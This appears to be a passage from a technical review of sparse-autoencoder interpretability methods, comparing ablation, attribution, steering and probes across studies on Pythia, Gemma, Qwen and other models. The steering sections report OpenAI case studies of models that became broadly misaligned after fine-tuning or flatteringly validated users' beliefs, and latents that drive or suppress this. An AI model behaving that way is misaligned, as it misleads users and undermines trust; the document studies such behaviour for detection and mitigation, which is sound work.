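Removing a single latent measures how much the output depends on it while everything else stays intact. Removing a set measures how much the output depends on the whole group, which may not equal the sum of the single effects. In the earlier example of two latents feeding one tanh curve, removing either one changed the output by 0.61, but removing both changed it by 2.89. The sum can also be larger than the joint effect. If an output of 3 requires two latents to be active together, removing either one or both lowers the output by 3, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

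A small effect from removing one latent is weak evidence that the latent is unimportant, because another latent may carry the same information or later layers may compensate for the loss. Large effects from removing single latents are more informative, but a list of them can still give a wrong idea of how much the latents account for together.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how much the effect of removing attention heads one at a time can differ from the effect of removing them together in a Qwen model. Removing the most important of the heads it calls readers reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 0.09 nats (units of log-probability). Removing the readers together reduced it by 0.74 nats. A researcher who had tested the heads only one by one might well have dismissed them all.

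Keeping only a set and removing only that set can also give different results in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied both tests to individual neurons in a model built to have sparse connections, using 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Keeping only 20 neurons per prompt preserved at least 95% of the target token's probability on 14 of the 16 prompts. Removing the set reduced that probability at least fivefold on 11 prompts. On some of the others, a small set was enough to produce the right word, but the model still gave that word much of its probability without the set, presumably by another route. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect, so the large drops depended on which neurons were removed.

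Keeping only a set of latents is also more drastic than removing the set, because it moves nearly every latent in the model to its baseline value at once. The remaining latents then operate under conditions that never occur in ordinary text. Removing a set of 50 latents leaves the rest of the computation much closer to normal.

### Zero or the mean

The choice of baseline value affects which latents count as important. To first order, the average effect of ablating a latent over many prompts is

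average of (z − r)s = (z̄ − r)s̄ + cov(z, s)

where z is the latent's activation, r is the baseline, s is the slope of the output measure with respect to the latent, and a bar marks an average over prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives a decomposition of this kind. The covariance is the same for any fixed baseline. Zero ablation adds the product of the average activation and the average slope, whereas mean ablation makes that term vanish.

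Suppose half the subjects in a dataset are plural, and the output measure is the correct verb's logit minus the wrong verb's. One latent fires at 10 on plural subjects and at 0 on singular ones. It promotes plural verbs, so its slope is +0.4 on plural prompts and −0.4 on singular ones. Zero ablation gives an effect of 4 on plural prompts and 0 on singular ones, for an average of 2. Mean ablation, with a baseline of 5, gives an effect of 2 on both. A second latent fires at 5 on every prompt because a verb comes next, and its slope is always 0.4. Its effect is 2 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation.

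Mean ablation therefore measures only how the prompts differ, while zero ablation also measures what they share. Marks and colleagues chose mean ablation for verb agreement, and describe their fully ablated model as having information about the task but not about the particular input. For the biographies, where they had no matched pairs of prompts, they used zero ablation.

The faithfulness formula uses the baseline both to ablate the latents outside the set and to define a score of 0, the score of the fully ablated model. A faithfulness of 0.6 under one baseline is therefore not equivalent to 0.6 under the other. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such scores change with the ablation method.

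### In-context learning in Gemma

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers and about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They also studied a harder behaviour, in which the prompt gave pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small" and the model had to continue "fast →" in the same way. The 23 tasks included antonyms, translation, verb tenses and the capitals of countries.

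The original procedure needed changes. When the output measure covered only the last pair in the prompt, latents relevant to the task often appeared to hurt performance on the other pairs. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the gradients faded on the way back to earlier pairs, or that latents for copying dominated the last pair. They therefore scored all pairs except the first. They also combined each latent's effects over all tokens of the same type, such as all the arrows.

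Zero ablation replaced mean ablation because latents are usually zero. It probably also removes more information about the task. A latent for antonyms would fire on every prompt of the antonym task, so mean ablation over those prompts would keep it active and leave that information in even the fully ablated model.

To check the estimates, they disabled each active latent on the input, output and arrow tokens and calculated the correlation between estimated and actual effects. The correlation was relatively low before layer 6. For the dictionaries on attention and MLP outputs, it became adequate only in the last third of the model. They suggest the quality of their dictionaries, the difficulty of the tasks and the grouping of tokens by type as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

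The grouping is a plausible cause because disabling a latent on every arrow at once is a larger change than disabling it on one, and adding up the estimates ignores any interaction between the positions. The estimate itself may also be a cause, since Kharlapenko and colleagues used a single gradient throughout, although Marks and colleagues had switched to integrated gradients because of errors in early layers. Depth may matter too. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that layer 6 is much deeper than layer 2, where the problem ended in Pythia, but both layers are a third of the way through their models. Two models aren't enough to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that the unreliable part of a larger model is confined to its first two layers.

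They searched for latents only from layer 10 onwards because of these errors and because early layers mostly process individual words. The table shows the results alongside those for Pythia.

| | Pythia-70M, verb agreement | Gemma-1 2B, in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Layers left out of the test | First 2 of 6 | First 10 of 18 |
| Baseline in the faithfulness test | Mean | Zero |
| Keeping only the set | Under 100 components preserve most of the performance | 500 components give a faithfulness of 0.6 |
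| Removing the set | A few components eliminate the performance | Several hundred are needed for a similar loss |

When the researchers ablated only within layers 11 and 12, about 10 to 60 components were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.6. This may reflect how much the other, intact layers can do more than how compact the mechanism is.

Their best evidence that the ranking finds latents specific to a task is a comparison across tasks. For each task, they removed the highest-ranked latents until the task's faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks with the same latents missing. Most of the damage stayed within the original task, except among related tasks, such as translation between different pairs of languages. If the method had found latents that every task depends on, performance would have fallen on all the tasks.

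The researchers also used ablation to test a connection between two groups of latents. One group fires almost entirely on the outputs of completed pairs and appears to detect the task, while the other fires mainly on the arrows and appears to carry it out. Removing the detecting latents substantially reduced the activity of the corresponding executing latents on most tasks. The connection was unusually weak on two tasks, naming a person's profession and forming "-ing" verbs. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so they did not measure any influence the detecting latents have on where the model attends.

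### Choosing the set as a whole

Because the effects of individual latents aren't additive, the highest-ranked latents may not make the best set. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) didn't rank latents. They trained a mask that switches latents on or off, optimising it to preserve performance with as few latents as possible. On tasks such as verb agreement and spotting a missing dictionary key in code, they report smaller sets that recovered more of the logit difference than earlier methods did. Some of this advantage is expected, because they optimised the mask for much the same thing that the test measures. More convincingly, they used what they learned from the latents to design inputs on which the full model fails in predictable ways.

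*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to learn sets of latents, then tests them with the protocol of Marks and colleagues on CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It also finds that a small subset of latents governs the model's predictions. The paper ablates latents in the original model, but it ablates the connections between them in a linear approximation of that model, so the connection ablations cannot show whether the model itself uses those connections.

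### What a high correlation can hide

Most active latents have almost no effect on a given token, so estimates can correlate well with true effects even if they badly underestimate the most important latent. Suppose that 1,000 latents are active, and the estimates are correct for 990 with no effect and nine with an effect of 1. The remaining latent is the saturated one from the tanh example, with a true effect of 2.89 and an estimate of 0.42. The correlation between estimates and true effects is 0.81, the same as in Claude 3 Sonnet, yet the most important latent ranks tenth. Nothing suggests that the estimates for Claude 3 Sonnet had this kind of error, but the correlation alone could not rule it out.

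A correlation is also insensitive to scale, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true effect. And it depends on which units the researchers include. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with ablation for the tokens of a text, using Gemma-4-E4B and a Qwen3-8B model trained by DeepSeek. The correlation was lower when the comparison covered every token, probably because most tokens had low scores, so noise made up more of the variation.

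Errors in logits are easier to interpret, especially when compared with the errors of a trivial prediction. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports this comparison for verb agreement. A graph predicts how an intervention will change the activations of later latents. The researchers insert the predicted activations into the model, keep the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and compare the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. On 4,893 interventions with a true change of at least 0.034, the standard graph had an average error of 0.146, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. The graph was informative, but its average error was still more than half the average size of the true change. A modified graph tested in the same paper did worse than predicting no change, with an error of 0.285.

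They also replaced the predicted activations of the later latents with the exact ones. On 20 interventions during development, the average error was 0.136, compared with an average true change of 0.234. On the full set of 4,893, the error was 0.269, again worse than predicting no change. Even a graph that predicted every later latent perfectly would have failed this test, because the intervention also changes the reconstruction error, which the procedure holds at its old value.

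## What happens when latents are turned up or down

Ablation usually keeps a latent within the range of values it takes on ordinary text, but steering often pushes it well beyond. Researchers typically steer on many tokens at once, including ones where the latent would have been zero, and keep steering while the model generates text. Each generated token becomes part of the model's input, so steering early in an answer can affect everything that follows. Researchers judge the resulting text, often using another language model as the grader, rather than measuring a change in one logit.

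Steering thus tests the effect a latent could have rather than the effect it actually has. Researchers still use it to check attributions, partly because it works for behaviours such as flattery, which can't be measured from a single next token.

### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to test the attributions they had computed for whole completions. In each of two case studies, they selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between bad and good completions. The first case study used the 35 pairs from the model that misbehaved broadly after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, an example of emergent misalignment. The second used the 148 pairs from the model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have.

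For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, aligned one. They then steered with each latent in both sets, turning it down in the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and up in the aligned model to see whether it appeared. A language model graded the new completions, and steering with random latents gave a reference range for the size of the effects.

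In both case studies, more latents from the attribution set changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger, whether the latents were turned up or down. Many of the leading latents in the first case study also had decoder directions pointing towards fitting tokens, such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. When the researchers turned it up in an aligned model, misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than with any other latent in either set. These figures are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model in the first case study showed no misalignment before steering. The latent fires most strongly on long political arguments and promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers call it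 the "provocative" latent. They were surprised that one latent could drive both behaviours. Exaggeration may be the link, since the latent also promotes "utterly" and "embrace", which would suit excessive agreement as well as hostility.

The attribution set may have done better because its comparison was more relevant, rather than because it used gradients. The attribution ranking compares bad and good completions from one model, while the activation ranking compares two models, which may differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. A fairer activation ranking would order latents by how much more active they are while one model writes its bad completions than while it writes its good ones.

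The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the researchers report the number of effective latents only in charts and don't state the steering strength. Some latents in any set of 100 should fall outside the reference range by chance, about five if that range covers 95% of random latents.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a latent caused the original completions. The provocative latent could make an aligned model hostile even if it had contributed little to the 35 misaligned completions. Turning it down in the misbehaving model is a closer test, but this can push the activation below zero, a value the encoder never produces, and it involves sampling new completions. A direct test would ablate the latent on the original prompts and measure the change in the log-probability of the original completions. For 100 latents and 35 prompt-completion pairs, that would take about 7,000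 forward passes, which is less compute than generating and grading new text for every latent.

### Swapping latents between questions

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison, in which only the rule for ranking latents differed. Their method, GradSAE, ranks latents by activation times gradient for the model's answer, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and keeps those with positive scores. The other rule ranks them by average activation alone. They tested both on Gemma 2 9B with SQuAD, a dataset of passages with several questions each, using only questions the model answered correctly.

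The first experiment tested ablation in layer 9. Removing the ten latents ranked highest by GradSAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 51.2%, while removing the ten ranked highest by activation reduced it only to 91.8%. Removing the ten lowest-ranked latents left accuracy above 98% with either ranking. Among roughly the top 50 latents, only 18% of those chosen by activation were also chosen by GradSAE.

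For the steering test, Shu and colleagues chose a second question about the same passage. They removed the original question's top latents and inserted the second question's top latents, using the activations recorded for the second question. They left the original question in the prompt and tested whether the model would answer the second one instead.

| Latents swapped | Answers the second question, GradSAE | Answers the second question, activation ranking |
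|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| About 50 | 3.4% | 0.2% |

The inserted values came from a real prompt, so this intervention is much gentler than multiplying a latent's maximum activation by ten. Even so, it became less effective when swapping more than ten latents. The researchers attribute this to a loss of coherence, as the edited activations become a worse reconstruction of anything the model would normally compute. Swapping the lowest-ranked latents never produced the second answer.

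GradSAE's advantage is partly due to its swaps changing more latents. Two questions about the same passage shared about 90% of their top latents when ranked by activation, compared with 50% when ranked by GradSAE, so the activation-based swap often replaced a latent with itself. Removing ten latents spoiled about half of the answers, but inserting ten produced the intended alternative only 8% of the time, so the top latents were often necessary for an answer without being enough to produce a different one.

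### Input scores and output scores

Neither study explains why some latents steer well and others badly. Arad and colleagues proposed two scores to separate latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote particular output tokens. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a latent.

The input score uses up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens, one per sentence, that appear among those 20 tokens. The output score comes from amplifying the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". After a forward pass, take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's output, and write p for its probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary. Then

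P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

For any token the model is likely to choose, r is tiny compared with V, so the first factor is close to 1. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of the latent's best token. The latent that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

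Across 6,800 latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores were high mainly in the last third. Both tended to be low in between. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that accompanies their top token. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts steering by letting the models continue 50 neutral openings by 20 tokens and counting how many generated tokens were among the latent's 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 among latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Selecting by score also helped within the later layers, where the average without selection was already about 0.8, so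 the score does more than identify late latents.

This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. A latent that strongly promotes "hair" after one neutral opening will probably promote it after others. A better test would compare the generated text with an independent description of what the latent means.

### Sparse latents against simple baselines

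Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had already built such a test, *AxBench*. They took descriptions of latents from Neuronpedia, a public website that labels latents automatically, and asked Gemma models to follow ordinary instructions while steering them towards the described concept. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

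Sparse latents averaged 0.165 on this scale, far below the 0.894 for describing the concept in the prompt. They also scored below the difference in means (0.239), a direction that researchers get by averaging activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. This baseline requires labelled examples but hardly any training.

Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose, for each concept, the latent that best detects it. These latents were much better at detecting concepts but no better for steering. The chance that a text with the concept would score higher than one without it rose from about 70% to 92%, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

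Arad and colleagues then ran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B with latents selected by output score. The table sets their results beside the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights), Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples), Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
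| Difference in means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse latents, no selection, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01, Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their selected latents with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Their own unselected latents already scored much higher than in the original study, perhaps because of different instructions or a different judge. Compared with those unselected latents, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, where most of the apparent improvement was present before any selection.

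The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the cutoff, while the other methods were tested on all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can use a low output score as a warning, but it doesn't give them a better latent. The selected results support the narrower conclusion that some latents steer about as well as directions trained with labels, and that one forward pass can help identify them.

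Poor labels may explain another part of the weak results, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If a latent promotes text about baseball but its label mentions only a particular word, steering can work well and still get a concept score of 0. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. For several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting.

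Removing the output-score filter from their procedure lowered the scores only modestly, so better labels seem to have helped even when the latents weren't tested for their effects on output. This average also covers only selected pairs, and the simpler labels improved prompting results too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as a change from the original benchmark, but Wu and colleagues report doing this for every concept, so this choice is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

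### Selecting latents by their effect on confidence

The output score can miss latents whose effects the logit lens doesn't describe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a rule that does not require a list of tokens. For the model's k most probable next tokens, they define

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

and calculate how much Cₖ changes when they amplify a latent on a neutral prompt. With k = 1, the value they used, this depends only on the probability of the most likely token. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, C falls from 1.61 to 0.11, a change of −1.50. They prefer latents with large changes in either direction, so a latent can qualify by making the model more certain or less certain.

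They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and compared both selection rules using the scoring method of AxBench.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. They may have calculated the larger figure differently, for instance by averaging percentage gains over individual autoencoders. Even the smaller gains are probably overstated. For each autoencoder, they tried several subsets of latents, some containing only a handful, and kept the one that steered best. Some subsets will score well by luck, so a fair estimate would require testing the chosen subset on new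 concepts.

The rule by itself also does not distinguish useful latents from merely disruptive ones. A latent that makes the model repeat one irrelevant word would produce a large change in confidence. The benchmark penalises such text, so the improved scores suggest that disruptive latents did not dominate the selected sets.

In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents steer better. They had a language model describe when each latent fires and then predict its activity on other texts. An autoencoder's average score on this test had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with its steering score, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. Interpretability had almost no relation to how much an autoencoder gained from selection (−0.07). These results compare whole autoencoders, so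 they do not directly show how interpretability relates to steering for single latents.

### Dose and coherence

All of these results depend on how strongly the researchers turn the latents up or down. When Arad and colleagues turned the hair latent up slightly, it had no visible effect. A moderate increase produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and a large increase produced only the word "hair", repeated. Testing only the slight increase would have suggested that the latent does nothing.

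Dose has no standard unit. Wu and colleagues use multiples of the latent's own maximum activation, while Arad and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation that any latent has on the prompt. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion to the attribution study, uses a fixed dose on every token, equal to 0.4 times the median length of the residual stream vector. This moves the vector the same distance whichever latent is steered, but it pushes some latents further outside their usual range than others. If the median length is 100, for example, every latent receives a push of 40, which is four times the maximum for a latent that never exceeds 10 but an ordinary value for one that often reaches 60.

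The alternative is to find the best dose for each latent. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 doses on ten instructions per concept, chose the best dose using five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. This keeps a lucky choice of dose from inflating the score, but a choice based on five answers is still noisy.

Suppose a low dose scores 0 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency. A medium dose scores 1, 1 and 2, and a high dose scores 2, 0 and 0. The overall scores, which are the harmonic means, are 0, 1.2 and 0. The overall score is zero both when the latent has no effect and when it ruins the answer, so the separate scores are needed to tell these cases apart. Wu and colleagues found that, for all methods, answers followed the instruction steadily less well as the dose increased. The concept score kept rising with dose in later layers,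 but in earlier ones it rose and then fell.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". When the aim is to suppress a behaviour, such damage can be mistaken for success, because a grader may find nothing malicious in an answer that makes no sense. OpenAI therefore scored incoherence alongside misalignment. All but one of the latents that made misaligned models behave better also increased incoherence. The exception responds to instructional, explanatory text and is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Turning it up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

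### Why steering and attribution disagree

A latent's attribution is its activation times its slope, which is the change in the output per unit of activation. The effect of steering depends on the slope and the amount added to the activation, so attribution and steering can rank the same latents in opposite orders. Suppose latent A has an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 0.8, while latent B has an activation of 6 and a slope of 0.1. Their attributions are 0.4 and 0.6, so B contributed more to this output. But if we added 10 to each activation and the slopes stayed constant, A would change the output by 8 and B by 1.

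A latent can also contribute a lot to the output even though turning it up changes little. On the tanh curve from the earlier examples, reducing the activation from 4 to 0 lowers the output by 2.89, but doubling it to 8 raises the output by only 0.11, because the curve is nearly flat above 4. Someone who tested the latent only by turning it up would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

OpenAI's companion study contains a similar asymmetry, in the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most when fine-tuning on bad advice made a model misaligned. Turning some of them back up made misaligned models behave better, but turning down many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Latents for misaligned personas had an effect in both tests, causing misalignment when turned up in the original model and reducing it when turned down in misaligned models. OpenAI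 concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment while the others protect against it. A first-order estimate can't represent this difference, since it predicts that reversing the change to a latent will reverse the effect. However, the two directions were tested on different models, so differences between the models could explain part of the asymmetry.

Attribution and steering also measure effects on different text. In OpenAI's case studies, attribution was applied to completions that the model had already written, whereas steering samples new ones. Once a new completion becomes hostile or helpful, the model tends to continue that way, so a latent can change the behaviour through a process that played no part in the original completion. Among the ten latents that most improved the misaligned models' behaviour, several concern advice and answers to questions, but one fires on grief-filled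 notices and another on quotations in official announcements. Turning up the last two may simply impose a sombre or formal tone that makes malicious text less likely, whether or not the original model relied on them to behave well.

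## Why strong activation does not imply strong effect

Attribution picked out influential latents better than activation did, both on the two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet and in OpenAI's case studies. But researchers seldom rely on the size of an activation alone. They usually look for latents whose activity varies with the behaviour they are studying, for example by correlating a latent's activation with the probability of the right answer, comparing its average activation on two classes of prompt, or looking at its weight in a linear probe (a linear model trained to predict something from activations). Such statistics might have matched attribution in these comparisons, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026) conclude in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that in general one cannot infer from them how the output will respond when someone steers or ablates the latent.

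### Functions that agree on every natural prompt

In one example, two activations are always equal, H = (X, X), and the output equals the second. Across natural prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first activation does, so a probe on the first activation has a slope of 1 and predicts that steering it up by 1 will raise the output by 1. But steering changes only the first activation, and the output depends only on the second, so the effect is 0.

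More prompts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Consider all the functions

m(x) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

where t can be any number. The two activations are equal on every natural prompt, so the bracket is zero and all these functions give the same output. Yet steering the first activation up by one unit changes the output by t, which could be 0, 1 or −50. Any correlation, class difference or probe weight would be the same in all of these cases, because it depends only on activations and outputs that are themselves the same.

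This construction extends to a whole network. Let V be the span of the differences between the activations of natural prompts. If an intervention's average change to the activations lies even partly outside V, we can add a linear function to the model that is zero on every natural prompt but shifts the intervention's effect by any chosen amount. The model's behavior on natural prompts therefore cannot determine the size or sign of the effect.

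This holds only if we have no grounds for ruling out the altered functions. Knowing that the output is smooth does not rule them out, because adding a linear function leaves the curvature unchanged. The intervention must also move the activation outside V, the observed span, as it nearly always did in the study's data. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, while the activation at a single token has between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. For the median latent, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering vector lay outside V.

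That figure is partly due to how small the groups are. A large and varied collection of text might span every direction, and this argument would then no longer apply. A researcher with access to the model can still get the missing information from a gradient or an ablation.

### Where the probe's prediction goes wrong

Even when V contains the intervention, a probe can mispredict its effect. Suppose that a probe predicts the output from a latent's score s, the projection of the last token's activation onto the latent's decoder direction, and that its fitted slope is β. Write u for a step of one unit along that direction and γ for the gradient of the output, averaged over prompts. The probe predicts that the step will change the output by β, while the attribution is u · γ. Now let p be the change in all the activations that accompanies a one-unit rise in s across natural prompts. Adding and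 subtracting p · γ gives

β − u · γ = (β − p · γ) + (p − u) · γ

The term β − p · γ is due to curvature. A probe fits one straight line through outputs from different prompts, while the gradient describes how the output responds near each prompt. Take the earlier tanh curve, M(z) = 3 tanh(z/2), and a latent that is 4 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest, with nothing else varying. The probe's line rises from 0 to 2.89 over that range, so its slope is 0.72. But the curve's slope is 1.5 at 0, where most prompts lie, and 0.11 at 4, which averages to 1.36 over all prompts. The probe would predict only about half of the average effect of a small steering step. This error disappears if the output is linear or the activations follow a normal distribution, but those of sparse latents are far from normal.

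The other term, (p − u) · γ, comes from omitted variables. Across natural prompts, other activations change along with the latent, but steering does not change them. In the example of two equal activations, p is (1, 1) and u is (1, 0), so p − u is (0, 1), which accounts for the entire error of 1. This error can arise in many places in a sparse dictionary. For example, latents for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers presumably often fire on the same prompts, so a probe on one could measure an effect that comes from the other.

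Many probes also omit a latent's activations on every token but the last, while ablation removes the latent wherever it fires. If a latent fires on a person's name but not on the last token, such a probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect, even if the real effect is large.

Ablation adds another source of error because the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a latent fires at 10 on a tenth of prompts, where each unit raises the output by 0.5. On the other prompts it is zero, and each unit would lower the output by 0.1. Its average activation is 1 and the average slope is −0.04, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of −0.04, a slight suppression. But the latent raises the output by 5 on each prompt where it fires, or by 0.5 on average across all prompts. The difference is the covariance between activation and slope, the same term that appeared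 in the comparison of zero and mean ablation. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the latents they examined, depending on the model, and that it reversed the sign of the estimate for 4% to 26%.

When a probe and an attribution disagree, the probe is sometimes closer to the result of a full ablation. Another of their examples, which they use to illustrate the covariance, has an activation z that is 0 or 2 equally often and an output of z²/4. Setting z to zero changes the output by −0.5 on average, exactly as the probe predicts, whereas the attribution is −1. The probe is right because the prompts where z is already zero have the same output that the others would have after ablation. Real prompts seldom allow such a clean comparison, because a prompt on which the latent is inactive usually differs in other ways too.

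### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a residual-stream dictionary at one layer. The eleven tasks included capitals, birthplaces, antonyms, arithmetic and sentences like the one about John and Mary. The researchers used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test the predictions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for each task.

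The estimates were made within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, because a probe fitted to a whole task mostly captures differences in the answer and in prompt length. In the median case, these differences accounted for 63% to 82% of the probe's coefficient.

FDFI scores how important each latent is for predicting the output while allowing for correlations among latents. Selecting candidates with FDFI produced 756 testable pairs of a latent and a task. For a unit steering step, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient.

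Noise alone doesn't explain the overall pattern, because a simulation with only noise produced clearly higher ratios than the observed ones. Noise could still account for some of this gap, since a coefficient fitted to a handful of prompts can be large by chance. The evidence is weaker for individual latents, and the gap was statistically clear in 227 of the 756 combinations. In 141 cases both the attribution and the coefficient were clearly different from zero, and in 27 of these they had opposite signs.

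### Predicting ablations

The table compares predictions with the measured effects of zeroing one latent at a time on held-out prompts. Each cell gives the gradient's result, then the probe's. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Correct sign | Average error | Correlation with measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% / 21% | 0.026 / 0.329 | 0.94 / 0.24 |
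| Gemma-2-2B | 91% / 22% | 0.097 / 0.216 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% / 17% | 0.082 / 0.196 | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% / 35% | 0.009 / 0.308 | 0.97 / 0.42 |

The probe's sign accuracy looks worse than guessing because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe used only the last token, so it predicted zero whenever the latent was inactive there. Probes that averaged over all prompt tokens largely avoided this problem, but in most models they still disagreed with the attribution's sign about as often as the last-token probe did, or more often. In the Gemma models, the gradient nearly always had the right sign but predicted size less reliably.

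Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first of the 39 it selected for this task raised that probability only to 0.353. Removing the latent ranked 23rd changed the activations a quarter as much but raised it to 0.403, so this latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. A single backward pass predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations for the two removals, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201.

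The researchers chose this case by a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI, so it is an illustration and not further evidence. Adding up gradient estimates can also fail, as it did for another prompt from the same example, about Italy. The researchers separately removed two sets of ten latents, one chosen by FDFI and one by attribution. The summed estimates predicted that each removal would raise the probability of "Italian", but it fell from 0.622 to 0.562 for the FDFI set and to 0.593 for the attribution set.

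### How far a gradient can predict steering

In the steering tests, the researchers added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt. For the tests with small steps, they chose the latents with the largest probe coefficients. The attribution was closer to the measured response than the coefficient was in all 380 cases, and in the median case the coefficient was 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution's success is unsurprising, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over such small steps.

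Larger steps are a better test of the attribution. When Guo and colleagues steered the FDFI-selected latents by their maximum activation, the attribution differed from the response by more than half of its own size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it did so in 65% to 74%. These figures may understate the gradient's error, because the researchers measured the response as half the difference between steering up and steering down. This measure cancels out curvature that affects both directions equally, but that curvature would still change the response to steering in only one direction.

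The rankings also identified the best latent less often as distance increased. For the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two candidates, the table shows how many times each ranking put the latent with the largest response per unit of steering first. Random choice would be right in about 3.

| Ranked by | One standard deviation of the score | Maximum activation | Twice the maximum | Five times the maximum |
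|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 10 | 5 |

Steering studies often use doses several times a latent's maximum activation. At such doses, attribution is barely better than chance at finding the latent with the strongest effect. Attribution can therefore suggest candidates for steering, but researchers have to test them at the intended dose.

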